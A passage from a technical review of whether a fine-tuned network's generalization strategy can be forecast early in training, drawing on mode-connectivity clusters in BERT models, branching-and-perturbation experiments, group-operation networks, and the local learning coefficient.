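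| MNLI | ID | Accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 | 2.50 |
| MNLI | HANS lexical overlap | Accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 | 1.86 |
| QQP | ID | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.00 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.40 |
| CoLA | ID | Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.06 |
| CoLA | OOD | Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.60 |

The MNLI clusters differ by about 20 percentage points on the lexical overlap items. The best of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scored about 16 percent. But a score that low is not enough to place a model in the smaller cluster, because scores in the larger one have a standard deviation of 11 points. If those scores are roughly normally distributed, about one in ten of the larger cluster's 88 models also scored below 16 percent.

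Cluster membership accounts for about 29 percent of the variance in overlap accuracy, as calculated from the clusters' sizes, averages and standard deviations. Juneja and colleagues also used a finer measure, the difference between a model's distances from the two cluster centers. With 256 examples per path, its correlation with overlap accuracy had a magnitude of 0.65, which corresponds to about 42 percent of the variance. The correlation was stronger with 512 examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later study of the same 100 models, calls the split by connectivity "essentially equivalent" to the split by overlap accuracy, but these figures support a weaker link.

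### The syntactic reading of the MNLI clusters

The larger cluster looks better on the overlap items alone, but models that did well on items where the constituent heuristic fails tended to belong to the smaller cluster. A model can use the constituent heuristic only if it detects which strings of words form grammatical units. Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster syntax-aware because its models tend to pick up shortcuts that depend on grammatical structure, and the smaller cluster syntax-unaware because its models treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

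A general reluctance to answer yes cannot explain this pattern, since it would raise a model's scores on both kinds of item. The clusters might instead differ only in their use of word order, not grammar. But the subsequence heuristic depends on word order and not on grammatical units, and scores on the subsequence items separated the clusters less clearly than scores on the other two kinds. Juneja and colleagues therefore rejected the word-order explanation.

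"Syntax-aware" is a relative description, because the models in both clusters follow shortcuts and the label depends on which shortcuts they follow more often.

### Cluster membership during training

The result closest to a forecast comes from the QQP models. Juneja and colleagues repeated the 100-by-100 comparison at three stages of fine-tuning and tracked how each model moved relative to the two clusters. Models near the center of a cluster moved even closer to the center. Some models near the boundary of the poorly generalizing cluster drifted toward the larger cluster. The researchers concluded that basins can trap training runs, so longer training would not have moved the central models into the other cluster. From this, they inferred that the final heuristic might be detectable early.

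They described how the same 100 runs that defined the clusters moved, and did not test that inference by forecasting new runs. They also did not compare the method with the base rate or with a direct PAWS-QQP test of the same early checkpoints. If the QQP clusters were as unequal in size as the MNLI clusters, a forecaster who always named the larger one would be right 88 percent of the time. The runs that changed position were those near the boundary, which are the ones a forecaster most needs help with.

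The choice of task also limits the result. The two QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 in average F1 on the diagnostic set, so even a perfect forecast of a run's cluster would be little help in predicting how the run handles rearranged questions. The behavioral difference is large on MNLI, but the comparison there covered only finished models.

Central QQP models kept their position across the stages examined, as we would expect if the outcome of those runs had already settled. But nobody disturbed the runs, so the result does not establish a decision point.

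### Other measurements of the same models

The smaller cluster might just contain slightly worse models, and the ID scores on QQP support this explanation. Every model in the smaller cluster scored at least 5 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on ordinary questions, but on PAWS-QQP, the diagnostic set, the best of them was only 0.6 standard deviations below it. A finished QQP model's ordinary F1 score is therefore a more reliable guide to its cluster than its PAWS-QQP score. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the word-order heuristic behind PAWS-QQP may be the wrong description of how these clusters differ.

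The MNLI evidence is more mixed. The clusters' averages lie further apart on ordinary pairs (2.5 standard deviations) than on lexical overlap (1.86), but when the gap is measured from the best model in the smaller cluster, it is larger on lexical overlap (1.3 against 1.0). The reversal on constituent items also counts against a simple difference in quality. For both tasks, the researchers measured ID performance and the convexity gap on the same validation set, and peculiarities of that set could make the two agree more closely than they would on separate data.

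Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two sets of weights, produced clear clusters on MNLI and QQP and predicted the diagnostic scores about as well as the convexity gap. Barrier height and the area under the loss curve along the line did less well. Barrier height had a correlation of 0.49 in magnitude with overlap accuracy. Juneja and colleagues suggest that basins may force models apart and that the resulting distance may determine the strategy.

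They also considered the opposite possibility, that there are no distinct basins and a larger gap only means that two models are further apart. The relation between gap and distance was different within clusters than between them, which suggests that distance does not fully explain the gap, though the division was not sharp. For forecasting, the cause of the gap matters less than how much computation it takes to measure. Euclidean distance requires no data and no evaluation of interpolated models, so the convexity gap is worth computing only if it predicts better.

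Sharpness measures how steeply the loss can rise close to a model's weights. Many researchers have proposed that models in wide, flat parts of the loss surface generalize better, though others dispute this. As a forecasting signal it would have one practical advantage, because an observer can calculate it from a single model without comparing that model with others. Juneja and colleagues used the formula

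sharpness = 100 × (L_max − L) / (1 + L)

where L is the model's loss and L_max is the highest loss they could reach when each weight w could change by at most ε(|w| + 1), with ε = 0.00001. They searched for that maximum with 8,192 gradient steps on 32,768 MNLI examples. The resulting values predicted overlap accuracy poorly, and much less well than a model's position relative to the two clusters. This rules out one definition of sharpness for one set of models. Other definitions might behave differently.

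### Cases without clear clusters

On CoLA, a single model accounted for every substantial convexity gap. That model generalized better than the other 47, by 2.6 standard deviations, while its ID score was almost exactly average. This is the cleanest separation of ID and OOD performance in the study, but it rests on one run. It also shows that the rarer basin is not necessarily the worse one. The researchers used a different training program for CoLA because it produced more pronounced barriers. In that program, the seed changed only the data order, so the classifier on top of BERT always started from the same weights.

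RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, did better than BERT on the lexical overlap items after fine-tuning on MNLI. Its fine-tuned models did not form clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT models. A set of runs can therefore have barriers between individual models without dividing into groups by strategy.

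The clusters also nearly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues first trained only the classifier on top of BERT, with the rest of the model frozen, and then trained everything together. Training the classifier alone is a convex problem, meaning that its loss surface has a single low region, so every run should start the second stage from nearly the same place. The convexity gaps became much smaller, and only a slight outlier remained.

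This suggests that the state of the classifier early in fine-tuning helps determine the basin. But the distribution of overlap accuracy shifted only slightly. If separate basins had caused most of the spread in accuracy, removing them should have changed that distribution more. Scores also varied widely within the larger cluster, so basin membership is one of several contributors to a model's strategy.

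### Whether a barrier implies a different mechanism

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) give a more general account of the link in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They define a model's mechanism by the changes to an input that leave the model's performance intact. In one of their datasets, each small photo of an object contains a 3-by-3 box whose position indicates the object's class. A model may classify the photo by recognizing the object or by just locating the box. The experimenter can tell which by moving the box at random, or by replacing the photo and leaving the box where it was. Two models are mechanistically similar if the same set of changes leaves their performance intact.

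Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must use dissimilar mechanisms if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for different weights that produce the same function. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and test it on larger image networks. In the main test, they trained a model on photos with boxes and then fine-tuned it on photos without them. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept using the box. With large learning rates, loss rose along the line between the two models, and the fine-tuned model no longer depended on the box.

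They also used the barrier in training. They started with a model trained on photos of which 60 percent had a box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 photos without boxes. During fine-tuning, one penalty pushed the new model's weights to a point where the loss was high along the line back to the original model. A second penalty brought the model's internal representations of photos with and without the box closer together.

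After ordinary fine-tuning with a small learning rate, accuracy fell to 17.5 percent when the box moved at random, and the model still gave the answer indicated by the box 90.1 percent of the time when the photo was replaced. With the two penalties, accuracy in the first test was 73.4 percent, and the model followed the box in the second test 8.75 percent of the time. This is evidence that a change of strategy can accompany leaving a basin. However, both penalties contributed to the result, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the barrier.

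The conjecture does not imply that two models with no barrier between them share a mechanism. Consider a model that predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on examples in which x₁, x₂ and y are always equal. The weights (1, 0) fit perfectly using only the first input, and (0, 1) fit perfectly using only the second. Every weighted average of the two, such as (0.5, 0.5), also fits perfectly, so there is no barrier between them even though their mechanisms differ. Lubana and colleagues regard such cases as mostly theoretical for networks found by ordinary training, but a forecaster still cannot treat the lack of a barrier as proof of a shared strategy.

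Barriers also depend on details of training that have no obvious connection with strategy. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights with different data orders. Some had eight layers but no nonlinear steps, so they could compute only linear functions of their input. When two such networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent, averaging their weights produced a network that made hardly more test errors than either one. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the error barrier was about 74 percentage points, although each network alone was more than 90 percent accurate. These linear classifiers probably did not follow very different rules.

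In a network with one hidden layer, Altıntaş and colleagues found a test-error barrier of 2.86 points with Adam at a high learning rate. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 5 percent of training reduced the barrier to 0.23 points. They interpret this as a sign that connectivity is determined early in training. It also means that a forecaster cannot reuse a cutoff for "large" barriers from one training setup in another.

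### Rearranged neurons and other symmetries

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different weights, and a barrier can separate them all the same. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

f(x) = max(0, u₁x) + max(0, u₂x)

The network returns the absolute value of x both when u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1 and when u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 1, because switching between these settings only swaps the two units. Averaging the two sets of weights gives u₁ = u₂ = 0, and the resulting network returns 0 for every input. In larger networks, the units of any hidden layer can be reordered without changing the function, as long as the weights of the next layer are reordered to match. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 such arrangements, according to *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022).

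Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these permutations account for most barriers, so that nearly all solutions found by ordinary training would share one basin if their units were in matching order. Using more than 3,000 trained networks, they compared barriers between independently trained image classifiers with barriers between randomly permuted copies of a single classifier. The two kinds of barrier changed similarly with network width, network depth and task difficulty, which is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

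Ainsworth and colleagues tested it more directly, using algorithms that match the units of one network to those of another based on either their responses to data or their weights alone. After matching, they found no barrier between two independently trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photo collection. On the larger ImageNet collection, matching lowered the barrier but did not remove it. They also constructed artificial solutions that no permutation can connect.

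If the 12 BERT models in the smaller MNLI cluster differed from the rest only in the order of their units, the two basins would have no bearing on strategy. Juneja and colleagues checked for this by applying Ainsworth and colleagues' matching methods to the neurons within each of BERT's attention heads (the parts that draw information from other words). The best match was the existing order. This is plausible because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights, so there was no reason for their units to change order. The methods are approximate, so a better permutation could still exist. But permuted copies of a network give identical answers to every input, so permutation alone cannot explain why the two clusters differ on HANS by 20 points on average, though it may contribute to the barriers.

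The check also left out some ways of changing a model's weights without changing the function it computes. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes these for the attention layers of a transformer. An attention head compares words by multiplying two sets of weights, called queries and keys. If we multiply one set by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse, suitably arranged, the changes cancel and the head computes the same function. The two sets of weights that carry information onward can be changed in the same way. All these changes are possible in a model that marks word positions by adding a vector to each word, as BERT does.

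Many newer language models use rotary encoding, which marks position by rotating the queries and keys. Tran and colleagues show that rotary encoding leaves far fewer equivalent forms of each head. They also find in experiments that the position encoding affects whether linear connectivity appears. A study that compares runs by their barriers should therefore match attention layers in more ways than the BERT check did, particularly if the runs started from different weights.

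### Which runs can be compared

Recent work puts the BERT result in a rather special class. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, distinguish models that branched from a shared partly trained model, models whose units were matched after training, and independent models with no matching. Straight low-loss lines are common between models of the first two kinds. For independent models of any complexity, Tian and colleagues had to construct curved paths, moving one layer at a time and retraining briefly after each move. Their method worked for a wide range of image classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended it to a model that generates images and a model that matches images with text.

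Curved paths don't help much to tell strategies apart, because they seem to exist between almost any two trained models. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between high-scoring and low-scoring BERT models along which MNLI loss stayed nearly constant but loss on lexical overlap items rose. In the box experiments, Lubana and colleagues likewise joined models that used the box to models that ignored it. A strategy can therefore change gradually along a path where ID loss hardly changes.

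Linear interpolation does distinguish groups of models, but for independently pretrained runs the results mostly reflect how each network's units are ordered. Comparing many such runs together would require a single ordering of each network's units that aligns it with all the others. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that earlier evidence supports only the weaker claim that each pair of networks can be aligned by its own permutation. When it interpolated among three networks at once, barriers fell as the networks became wider, which is the first sign that a common ordering may be possible. It also found that one permutation can align two networks throughout their training, so a pair of runs might not need to be realigned at every checkpoint.

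Theory so far covers much simpler networks. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in certain linear networks the perfect solutions form separate regions that no path can join, even a curved one, and that permuting the units is enough to connect them. For networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear units, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* shows that as width increases, the barrier left after matching falls, rises and then falls again.

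When Ainsworth and colleagues matched networks with independent starting weights, the barriers were high at first and shrank gradually during training. Runs from a shared pretrained model instead start close together and separate later. In both cases, comparisons very early in training may therefore be of little use for predicting the final grouping.

### The cost of a comparison

A convexity gap is measured between two models, so it isn't meaningful for a new run alone. The observer needs reference runs that share the new run's pretrained model, data and training procedure, because the groupings were different with RoBERTa and with the head-first procedure. To use the clusters as Juneja and colleagues tracked them, the observer also needs checkpoints of the reference runs saved at the same stage of training as the new run. The labels still have to come from a diagnostic set.

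For BERT, a 100-by-100 comparison took 114 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Fine-tuning the 100 QQP models took about 500. Once these reference models exist, comparing one new checkpoint with all 100 would take only one to two and a half GPU-hours at the same rate, depending on whether the original figure covered each pair once or twice. Finishing the new run would take about five, so each forecast would save only a little compute. At BERT's size, it would take well over a hundred forecasts to save as much compute as the reference set used. For much larger models, the first obstacle would be training enough reference runs to find a basin that only 12 in 100 of them enter.

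## Branching and perturbing a run to find when its outcome is fixed

The QQP models that stayed near the center of their cluster might still have moved if they had been trained on the rest of their data in a different order. Branching tests this by stopping a run at step k, copying the model, and training each copy to the end with its own random data order. If the copies finish alike, the randomness after step k could not change the outcome. Repeating this for many values of k shows when the outcome became fixed.

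When a run's outcome counts as fixed depends on what it means for copies branched from the same checkpoint to end up alike. Most branching experiments test whether the copies end in the same loss basin, and a few compare the copies' individual answers. An experiment with small networks that learn group operations compares the rules the copies follow, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

### Copies that end in one basin

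Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, applied the design to five image classifiers. The copies of each network differed in data order and in the random alterations made to the training images. After training, they measured the error barrier at 30 points on the line between two copies. They called a network stable at step k if the average barrier across nine combinations of initial weights and data orders was below 2 percentage points.

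| Network | Image collection | Copies stay connected from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 of 63,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 of 63,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

When the copies separated at the start, only LeNet's stayed connected. For the other four networks, the error on the line between copies rose to the level of random guessing. The two ImageNet figures are based on test error. By training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step Frankle and colleagues tried.

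Copies made later in training have less time to drift apart, and copies made at the last step are identical, so late stability could be an artifact of the shorter training. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full length, whatever the step k at which they were made, and restarted the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones. The copies stayed together because of the network's state at step k, and the amount of remaining training made no visible difference.

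*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) reports an even earlier transition. Copies of a ResNet-20 trained separately after the first two or three of 200 epochs ended in the same basin, on both CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. Other convolutional networks gave similar results.

Fort and colleagues also counted the test images that two copies labeled differently and divided by the number expected if the copies made independent errors. Copies in the same basin still disagreed on some images, and they disagreed less the later they had separated. This trend continued long after the barrier had vanished, even with a constant learning rate and enough training for the differences to level off. The basin was therefore fixed within a few epochs, before many of the individual answers were.

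They found one sign of this transition that an observer can measure without making copies. The neural tangent kernel measures how a small training step on one example would change the network's output on another. The kernel changed quickly in the first few epochs, and its rate of change fell along with the barrier between copies before leveling off. An observer could use that slowdown to estimate when a run's basin is fixed, but not to identify which basin it is.

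Neither study connects basins with specific generalization strategies. Both used ordinary test images and had no diagnostic set that could distinguish, for example, a classifier that recognizes objects from one that relies on backgrounds. The early transition in image classifiers is therefore a reason to test whether strategy is also fixed early, but weak evidence that it is.

### How large a disturbance to use

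Different data orders disturb the copies at every step. Kwok and colleagues instead added noise only once and then trained both copies on identical data, so they could test how the effect depends on the amount of noise. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, noise at 0.01 percent of the scale of the initial weights led to a large barrier when added at the start of training, but had much less effect when added 0.5 percent of the way through. Noise of 10 percent could still produce a barrier when added at the halfway point.

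A decision point is therefore defined only relative to a stated perturbation. For forecasting, the natural choice is the ordinary randomness of the remaining training, because the run will undergo it. If a network reaches the same outcome under a new data order but not under a 10 percent perturbation, its outcome is fixed for practical purposes.

Whether the copies separate also depends on the direction of the noise. Kwok and colleagues compared noise in random directions with noise that imitates one extra training step. At initialization, either kind was enough to separate the copies. Later in training, the networks withstood random noise better than the training-like noise. A test with random noise can therefore make a run look settled when ordinary training could still change its outcome.

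Reordering one copy's units to match the other's did not lower the barriers. Since the copies started from identical weights, Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies had come to compute different functions, though a better matching method might still remove the barriers. The copies' internal representations also differed more when the barriers were higher.

The timing depended on the training setup, so a decision point measured for one setup is a poor guide to another. Larger batches, a slower initial increase in the learning rate, and a wider network with fewer layers all made runs more stable, while weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) and the Adam optimizer made them less stable. Even runs with a wide network and a slow initial increase in the learning rate separated when noise was added at initialization.

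Fine-tuning usually starts from a more stable position, but more pretraining did not always make it more stable. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining did stabilize fine-tuning for image classifiers. They also fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and the barriers on two sentence-pair tasks were largest from the last checkpoint. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a much larger language model, on school mathematics problems.

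*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports a related effect, in which adding noise of a fixed size to a pretrained model's weights worsened its text predictions more the longer the model had been pretrained. The experiment measured the damage immediately, without training the noisy copies further, so it does not show that their final outcomes would diverge. Still, both results are evidence against the assumption that a well-trained starting point largely fixes the outcome of fine-tuning.

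The BERT runs also suggest that distance in weight space may be an unreliable substitute for barriers. The two rose together in the image experiments, but Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between them when fine-tuning BERT on one of the sentence-pair tasks.

### Language models in pretraining

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, branched small character-level transformers and trained each copy on the same remaining text in a different order. To measure how much the finished models disagreed, they took the average loss of the individual models and subtracted the loss of their combined prediction. The difference is zero when the models make identical predictions.

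They then compared the copies with runs that had separate seeds from the start. If b is the amount of training before the split and T the total, the share of disagreement that the copies lost was approximately

lost share = 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

By this formula, copies that split after 0.5 percent of training disagree about 8 percent less than independent runs do. The reduction is 34 percent for a split after an eighth of training and 63 percent for a split halfway through. The formula cannot hold all the way to the end of training, because at b = T it gives a reduction of 86 percent, but the copies are then identical and the true reduction is 100 percent.

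The curve rises steeply at first, but it has no break that would mark a decision point. This is compatible with the sharp transition in image classifiers, where the barrier disappeared early while the disagreement in answers kept shrinking. Text prediction also involves many separate choices, some of which may settle at step 1,000 and others near the end. Their average would change smoothly even if each one settled abruptly. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the remaining 37 percent at the halfway point whether a particular strategy is still open.

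The fine-tuning method also affects how far copies can diverge. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Copies trained this way from a late checkpoint disagreed a quarter to half as much as copies from the same checkpoint that had all their weights trained.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, 2026) looked for periods of training when a small disturbance grows. They trained a model with 77 million parameters on web text for 5,000 steps. At several checkpoints, they disturbed one copy at a nominal size of 0.00001 and trained it alongside an undisturbed copy on the same data. When they disturbed the weights at step 2,000 and trained both copies for another 200 steps, the copies gave different top predictions for the next token 35.7 percent of the time, with almost the same loss. The copies also gave different answers to 28 of 200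 questions about everyday physics, although both answered 56 percent correctly. When they made the same disturbance at step 4,000, the copies gave the same answer to all 200 questions.

The difference persisted after 1,000 further steps, when copies from the sensitive checkpoint disagreed on about 27 percent of top predictions and copies from the stable one disagreed on 1 to 1.5 percent. But the timing of the sensitive period varied across three runs with different seeds, where the checkpoints with the highest sensitivity scores were at steps 2,000, 1,500 and 3,500.

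These changed answers are poor evidence of a change in strategy. Each physics question offers two choices, so 56 percent is close to guessing, and Liu and colleagues trace the switched predictions to near-ties. When they repeated the experiment on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the copies disagreed on only 2.3 percent of top predictions after 1,000 steps. But about a third of the longer texts the copies generated differed, because one different token changes the input for every later token.

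Copies of a run may separate little near the end of training because they are taking very small steps, whether or not the outcome is fixed. The learning rate at a checkpoint correlated at 0.98 with how far the copies' updates later separated, compared with 0.64 for Liu and colleagues' sensitivity score. Adding that score to simple measures such as the learning rate did not consistently improve predictions of how held-out runs would respond. Restarting the learning-rate schedule, as Frankle and colleagues did with image classifiers, would help distinguish a run whose outcome is fixed from one that is only taking small steps.

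Branching a run requires copying the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses both to compute the next step. In the same experiments, disturbing either average had about as much effect as disturbing the weights, so copying only the weights and restarting Adam already disturbs the run.

### Two groups that agree on the training data

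In the group-operation experiment, each outcome corresponds to a named rule. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the set, as adding hours on a clock gives another hour. The experimenters trained small networks with one hidden layer to return the product of two elements. They chose two groups of equal size and trained on exactly the products on which both groups agree. A network could therefore fit all its training data and follow either group, or neither, on the remaining products.

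To get enough agreement, they built both groups from a smaller group H. Each element is a pair (h, k), where h comes from H and k is 0 or 1. In the plain version, multiplying two elements combines their h's and adds their k's, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The twisted version does the same, except that when the first k is 1, it applies a fixed rearrangement of H to the second h before combining the h's.

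Suppose H consists of 0, 1 and 2 with addition modulo 3, and the rearrangement swaps 1 and 2. Then (1, 0) times (1, 1) is (2, 1) in both versions, but (1, 1) times (1, 0) is (2, 1) in the plain version and (0, 1) in the twisted one. The versions agree in 24 of the 36 products, those where the first k is 0 or the rearrangement leaves the second h unchanged.

The main experiment used two groups of 120 elements each. The twisted group is S5, the group of all reorderings of five objects. The plain group is A5×Z/2Z, where A5 contains the 60 reorderings that take an even number of swaps and the 0 or 1 comes from Z/2Z. The two groups agree on 7,920 of 14,400 products, or 55 percent.

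Of 100 networks with different initial weights, about 4 percent learned S5 and 6 percent learned A5×Z/2Z. The other 90 percent or so fitted the training products without learning either group in full. Around ten successes are too few to tell which group the networks learn more often. A larger experiment, with 10,000 smaller networks, had enough successes to compare S4 and A4×Z/2Z, the corresponding groups for four objects. After training on the products these two groups share, 6.5 percent of the networks learned S4, 0.5 percent learned A4×Z/2Z and 93 percent learned neither.

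Even among the smaller networks that did learn a group, always predicting S4 would be right about 93 percent of the time.

When the experimenters trained networks on a random 60 percent of the products shared by S5 and A5×Z/2Z, the networks always learned the rest of the shared products too. They had therefore learned the part common to both rules rather than only storing individual products, though they usually did not extend that part to a complete group.

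The outcome varied with the choice of groups. For one pair with 96 elements each, the networks learned only the commutative group. For a pair with 100 elements each, they learned neither. The experimenters found no measure of group complexity that predicted the networks' preference in every case, although they had expected networks to prefer the simpler group.

### When the choice between groups settled

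Every training step used the whole training set, so the runs had no random data order, and the initial weights determined how each run ended. The outcome was still not predictable, because the slightest change in those weights might have led to a different one. To find when the outcome became robust to small changes in the weights, the experimenters added a small amount of random noise to them at evenly spaced checkpoints, resumed training, and checked which group the network ended with.

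At initialization, small disturbances could still change which group the network would learn. Later in training they no longer could, well before the group could be identified from the network's answers on the left-out products. This is the most direct evidence that the rule a network will learn can be settled before it shows in the network's behavior.

Resistance to noise did not always grow steadily. One network that eventually learned S5 moved briefly toward A5×Z/2Z around epoch 600, and its sensitivity to noise rose at the same time. An experimenter who had tested that run only at an earlier, less sensitive checkpoint could have concluded too soon that its outcome was fixed. Some runs may therefore have several periods in which the outcome is open, rather than a single decision point.

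The Gaussian noise pushed the weights in random directions. In the image classifiers Kwok and colleagues tested, such noise had less effect late in training than noise resembling a training step. If the same holds for these networks, training-like disturbances could have changed the outcome somewhat later in training. The result also comes from very small networks and concerns only the roughly one in ten that learn a group at all. How early the outcome is fixed in larger models, and why a small early difference has such lasting effects, are separate questions.

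### The local learning coefficient

To forecast which group a settled run will learn, an observer needs a checkpoint property that differs between the two outcomes. The property examined in the group experiments was the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how freely a model's weights can move near their current values without raising the loss much. Like sharpness, it can be estimated from a single model.

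Consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the model's own by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region shrinks too, and the LLC is the exponent λ that describes how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and the formula leaves out slower-changing factors. Take a model with two weights. If its loss is w₁² + w₂², the allowed region is a disk whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any value, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, and λ = 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disk by a factor of 100 and the strip by a factor of 10. A lower LLC means that fewer combinations of weights have to be exactly right, and researchers use it as a measure of how simple a solution is.

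The LLC of a finished network was somewhat informative about which group it had learned. Networks that had learned S4 tended to have a low LLC, a low training loss and small weights. Those that had learned A4×Z/2Z tended to have a higher LLC and training loss, though both were usually lower than in networks that had learned neither. S4 was also the more common outcome, which fits the idea that training favors simpler solutions.

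But many networks that had learned neither group also had a low LLC. They may have found some other simple rule that fits the shared products. The LLC was also closely correlated with the training loss, so the experiment cannot show that estimating the LLC, which takes extra computation, adds any information beyond the loss.

The LLC's timing also limits its use for forecasting. In the S5 experiment, the LLC dropped sharply whenever a network learned either group, but the drop came as accuracy on the left-out products rose, so tracking the LLC would have revealed the outcome no sooner than testing behavior. The LLC also fell in some networks that learned neither group, so a drop did not prove that a network had learned one. It described what a network had just done fairly well, and in separate runs trained on a random sample of S5 products, it tracked the gap between training and test accuracy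 better than the other complexity measures the experimenters tried.

### Learned rules that did not last

Networks that learned a group from the shared products kept it, and their answers stopped changing. Many networks that had learned neither group were still changing their answers late in training, much like the oscillating runs in the question-formation task. This could mean that a complete rule is stable in itself, so that any network following it will keep following it. The experimenters tested this by changing the training data of networks that already had the rule.

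The experimenters first trained networks on a random sample of products from S5 alone, and the networks reliably learned the whole group. They then replaced the training data with the products that S5 shares with A5×Z/2Z and resumed training. Although nothing in the new data contradicted S5, 7 percent of the networks partly lost it while still getting every shared product right. A few of these later relearned it. When the experimenters started with A5×Z/2Z instead, 8 percent of the networks partly lost that group.

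Two networks can therefore give the same answer to every possible input yet respond differently to further training. Their weights differ, and some ways of implementing a rule are apparently more likely to survive that training. This limits what a forecaster can learn from even a perfect direct test of behavior, because a checkpoint that applies a rule without error may still lose it if later data no longer distinguish that rule from its rival. In this case the risk was modest, since more than 90 percent of the networks kept the rule they had learned.

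### Using copies to judge a forecast

Branching can also show how accurate a forecast made at a given step can be. Let p be the share of copies from one checkpoint that end with a particular strategy. An observer who does not know the coming data order does best, on average, by predicting the more common result, which is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The average of this probability over many runs is the upper limit on the accuracy of forecasts based on any measurement of the model at that step.

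For example, suppose that at step 1,000 half of all runs have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.3, so 60 percent of runs adopt the strategy overall. The best possible prediction from the checkpoints would be right for 90 percent of the first half and 70 percent of the second, or 80 percent of all runs. A method that scores 78 percent at this step is nearly as good as possible, and improving it would raise accuracy less than waiting for a later checkpoint.

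Estimating p takes more copies than most of these experiments used. If two copies end with the same strategy, p could still have almost any value. Even if 20 copies all do, p could still be as low as 0.86 at the 95 percent confidence level.

Branching is useless for forecasting a single run that someone wants to cut short, because twenty copies made a tenth of the way through training take as much compute as 18 complete runs, while finishing the original takes less than one. Branching is worth the compute only for a set of reference runs, where it shows the step from which a less compute-intensive measurement could detect the outcome. In the group networks, the useful interval lies between the epoch at which noise stops changing the result and the epoch at which the result shows on the left-out products. A measurement that separated future S5 networks from future A5×Z/2Z networks within that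 interval would forecast the result, but the LLC changed too late to do so.

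## Why a small early difference can decide the outcome

In the group-operation experiment, small disturbances stopped changing which group a network would learn long before its answers revealed that group. For this to happen, a tiny difference in the starting weights must grow too large for ordinary noise to reverse while the model's behavior still looks much the same, which is possible even in a model with only two weights.

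### A model with two features

The following model is an original illustration and comes from no published study. It starts from the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which served earlier to show that two strategies need not have a barrier between them. In every training example both features, x₁ and x₂, equal 1 and the target is also 1. The output is therefore w₁ + w₂, and the loss is

L = ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)²

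As before, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, so the training data doesn't favor relying on one feature over the other.

In a network with several layers, the effective weight on a feature is a product of several trained numbers. We can imitate this by making each weight w a power of a number a, which training adjusts. The first feature starts slightly ahead, with a₁ = 0.010 and a₂ = 0.009. We assume gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, and write r for the remaining error, 1 − w₁ − w₂.

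If each w is a squared, the two numbers grow at the rates

da₁/dt = 2ra₁ and da₂/dt = 2ra₂

a₁ and a₂ grow by the same percentage at every moment, so their ratio never changes. The ratio w₁/w₂ therefore stays at (0.010/0.009)², or about 1.23. When the weights add up to 1, they are about 0.55 and 0.45, so the final model uses both features.

If each w is a cubed, the rates are

da₁/dt = 3ra₁² and da₂/dt = 3ra₂²

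Now the larger number grows by a larger percentage, so its lead widens. The ratio is no longer constant, but another quantity is. By the chain rule,

d(1/a)/dt = −(1/a²) × da/dt = −3r

This rate is the same for both features, so 1/a₁ − 1/a₂ keeps its starting value of 100 − 111.1 = −11.1. At the end a₁ is close to 1, so 1/a₂ is about 12.1 and a₂ is about 0.083. The second weight is then 0.083 cubed, or about 0.0006, and the first feature has more than 99.9 percent of the total.

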